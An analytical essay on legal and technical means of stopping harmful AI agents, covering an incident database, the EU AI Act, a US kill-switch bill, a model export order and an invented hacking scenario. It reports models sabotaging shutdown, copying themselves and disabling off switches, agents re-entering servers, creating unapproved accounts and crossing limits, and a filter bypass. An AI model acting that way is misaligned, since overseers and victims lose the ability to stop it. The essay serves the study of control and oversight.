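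Of the 972 unstopped systems, someone could have stopped 340 but did not. In the other 632 cases a stop was possible in principle, but by Perez's coding, legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Among systems that acted with little supervision, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face two months after the data ends.

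The 80 percent figure includes many incidents that were over before anyone could have reacted, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, so it does not show that four in five harmful systems were beyond anyone's control. The line between a stop and a late reaction is also hard to follow. When a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, the incident counted as unstopped, but Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash counted as a stop. As Perez acknowledges, the database is also less likely to include stops that quietly prevent harm.

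The finding about missing legal authority is weaker still, because it largely follows from the coding rules. Under those rules, the models had to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 had counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would have been 41 percent rather than 80. Perez accepts that the result depends heavily on this choice.

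Using language models made it practical to code every incident, but their answers often differed. The two models gave the same answer on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and on whether a stop was possible in only 60 percent. Matching answers were sometimes wrong too. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models' answers matched and changed the coding of five. Those 24 were harder cases, so the overall error rate may be lower.

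### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. More significantly, only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it.

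The table sets the main existing powers beside the American bill and the one American order so far.

| Power | Who can use it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The availability of a general-purpose model |
| Korea's information technology law | The head of any central government agency, if lives are in imminent danger | A system or service, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
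| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies, after a serious incident | A system, by suspension or recall |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not yet law | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | The largest developers' systems |
| US export order, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Foreign access to two Anthropic models |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe halt. The system's supplier must build in this ability, and the organization using the system must assign someone to oversee it. The Act does not specify what evidence justifies a stop or what counts as a safe state, and no public authority can use the stop function.

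A separate article of the Act requires the organization using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Someone whose computers the system is attacking has no power to suspend it. A victim can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Many agents may also fall outside these rules, because an agent that writes code or searches the web is not necessarily a high-risk system.

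The Commission has more leverage over the models that agents run on. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could stop many agents at once, including all the harmless ones that run on the model.

No American law written for AI lets an authority halt a running system. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but neither state's law empowers the office receiving the report to intervene.

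### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

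The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it applies to a company offering such a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

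*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. Because the definition depends on the developer's intentions rather than the operator's, it might cover cases where an operator deliberately sends an agent to steal.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the problems the attack caused. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a test, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time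 they reached Hugging Face, but a bill written in response to the attack should settle the point.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

A business under attack from a single agent would benefit most from the requirement that developers be able to suspend one account or pattern of use. Model providers can generally do this already under their contracts with customers. The bill would ensure that the largest providers keep this ability and let the government require them to use it.

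### The June 2026 export order

Before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

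The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company trained a new filter that blocked the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. According to Perez, the government has neither published the order nor stated its legal basis.

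The order shows how quickly and broadly cutting off a model can take effect. Every agent that depended on either model lost access to it, whatever the agent was doing. But the order concerned who could use the models, not what agents had done with them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American's agent could have kept breaking into computers. An export rule is therefore a poor substitute for a power to stop dangerous agents, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called its use here awkward.

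Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that supply computing, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could order them to interrupt a specified activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would give its reasons in each order and state what must happen before the activity can resume. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed. This power would suit agents much better than an export rule. But it would not have helped Hugging Face in July until somebody knew where the agents were running.

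### Infected machines and agents compared

Police removals of malware worked partly because investigators could easily identify the malware and test its removal, and because almost no owner wanted to keep it. These conditions often do not hold for AI agents.

| Feature | Infected machine | AI agent run by its operator |
|---|---|---|
| A recognizable target | Usually, a known file or pattern of traffic | Often not, since the same software and model also do legitimate work |
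| A tested removal | Often, on a similar machine | Rarely, since setups and tasks differ |
| An owner who gains | Nearly always | Only if the operator has lost control or is also a victim |
| Copies elsewhere | Common, and each may need its own removal | Possible, but a model provider may be able to cut them all off |
| A target that may work around the stop | Sometimes, usually with the attacker's help | Possibly, by itself and within minutes |

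In the Exchange operation, the FBI could give a judge a list of web shells and promise to delete nothing else. But an investigator who searched an AI agent operator's server might find only ordinary software and a login for a commercial model. An agent is harmful because of what it does, and the victim usually sees that more clearly than anyone examining the server. Sometimes each action looks reasonable by itself, and Perez describes agents that gradually cross a line through a series of such small steps.

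Testing is difficult because the effect of stopping an agent depends on what it is doing at that moment. Perez recounts a 2013 accident in which firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and shut down the locomotive, as the railway's instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, so the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Someone who breaks into a server to stop an agent halfway through moving a company's records lacks even the kind of instructions the firefighters had. Programs designed to hunt down rogue AI remain untested proposals.

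Many copies of an agent can be easier to stop than many infected computers. Police had to send the PlugX removal command to thousands of machines one at a time, whereas a hundred agents that use the same account with a model provider all lose the model when the provider closes the account. This advantage disappears if the operator has downloaded a model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a powerful model's files are public, it becomes very hard to prevent people from using it.

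An agent may also try to avoid being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. In another, built from realistic and harmless situations, the rate was about 16 percent. Only two of the 1,213 recorded incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and one of those systems was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer. But the data ends before OpenAI's agents got back into a server that staff had rebuilt to keep them out.

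Perez distinguishes between a model and the program that runs it. A model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. The program sends the email, and it needs a password or a connection to do so. If someone cancels the password, the email doesn't go out, whatever the model outputs. The agent may then look for another password, so a stop works best when it relies on controls the agent can't reach.

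Other agents obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had adopted the owner's display name. A victim who tried this on an attacking agent would have to impersonate its operator and could not know what the agent would delete.

### Does Rule 41 fit an operator's own server?

The rule behind the Exchange warrant covers computers in at least five federal districts that have been "damaged without authorization". That includes an infected server but probably not an operator's own server, since the operator installed the agent and let it run. The damage must be to the computer that investigators want to enter, so the operator's server doesn't qualify because of damage the agent may be doing to other people's computers, however great.

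The rule would fit better if an attacker had hijacked the agent, because the attacker would then have changed how the operator's server worked. Prosecutors might also argue that an agent damaged the server without authorization by switching off logs or creating accounts its operator never approved. That argument is less convincing, because the Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool under the hacking statute in the Perplexity case. If a court took the same view here, damage the agent did to its own operator's machine would look more like an accident than an intrusion.

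A single rented server would also fail the five-district test. AI agents that attack through other people's accounts and machines might meet it if they had damaged those machines. But the warrant would then cover the intermediaries' computers, not the operator's. Investigators don't need a warrant for the victims' computers, because the victims can let them in.

Police don't need this provision to seize a single server in a known place. A judge in that district can issue an ordinary warrant for property used to commit a crime, and police can take the warrant to the hosting company. Seizing the server also stops the agent, so police can avoid the awkward argument that a power to seize a file includes a power to delete it. But several customers often share one physical machine, and seizing it would stop the others' work too.

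### An invented case: the flower importer

Suppose a flower importer with six employees keeps its accounts with an online bookkeeping service. At nine on a Saturday morning, the owner discovers that someone has used an employee's stolen password to download invoices all night and email 40 customers to ask what they pay for roses. The intruder is an AI agent that uses a commercial model and runs on a server rented from a hosting company. A market researcher told it to find out wholesale prices and then left for the weekend. Everyone is in the United States, and the importer knows only the server's internet address.

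| Who acts | What they may lawfully do | What that stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer (the victim) | Change the password, block the address on its own systems, warn customers | Further logins with that password | The agent, and perhaps a session that is already open |
| The bookkeeping service (the password issuer) | Cancel the password, end open sessions, block the address | The agent's access to the account | The agent, with any other passwords it has |
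| The host | Suspend the server, if its contract allows | The agent's program and everything else on the server | The model account, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| The model provider | Suspend the researcher's account, if its terms allow | All the researcher's agents that use that account | The program, which may finish a step or switch models |
| The police | Ask the companies to act, or seize the server under a warrant | The program, if they take the server | The model account, and any copy of the program elsewhere |

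The importer should call the bookkeeping service first. Canceling a stolen password takes minutes and deprives the researcher of nothing they were entitled to. The importer may not log in to the rented server, even if the agent has left it unsecured, because that would very probably be unauthorized access. Other researchers are studying ways to halt an attacking agent from the defender's own systems, but doing so might count as unlawfully sending a command that damages someone else's computer.

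Public records should show who hosts the server at that address. The host can suspend the server without reading anything on it, but this would also take down any client's website the researcher keeps there. Perez warns that abruptly cutting the power can destroy the logs needed to work out what happened, so the host should save a copy of the server first. The host could also pass a message to the researcher, who may be horrified and is the only person able to stop the agent, close the model account and delete the invoices.

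Unlike the host, the model provider can cut off the agent without touching the website. But the importer doesn't know which model the agent uses, let alone which account. The provider would also want some proof, because a competitor could invent a complaint to shut down a rival's agents. A copy of one of the emails and the times they were sent might be enough for the provider to find the account and confirm the report.

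Police are unlikely to be the fastest option. A warrant could take days, and no American law written for AI lets police order the model provider to stop the agent. The host might still answer a police officer faster on a Saturday than it would answer a flower importer. Police are more useful afterwards, when they can use a warrant to find out who rented the server and which invoices the agent copied.

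If the bookkeeping service, the host and the model provider all act, they will probably stop the agent by lunchtime, and none of them has to break into anything. But no law that Perez examined requires companies in their position to coordinate a stop. A participant in the group that fought the Conficker worm described the same problem, recalling that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Stopping the agent also won't recall the 40 emails or retrieve the invoices.

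The case becomes much harder if the researcher runs a downloaded model on a computer in the office, because there is no host or model provider to call. The importer and the bookkeeping service can still lock the agent out, and the researcher's internet provider might restrict the connection if its contract allows. In the Dutch studies, this kind of quarantine worked better than email against infected devices, but those customers had no reason to want the malware back. Only the researcher, or police with a warrant, can lawfully stop the program itself.

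Breaking in is most tempting in this version, especially if the agent moves on to a florist who is slower to notice it. But by then the importer's own account is safe, and the importer could still ask the bookkeeping service to watch for the agent in its other customers' accounts.
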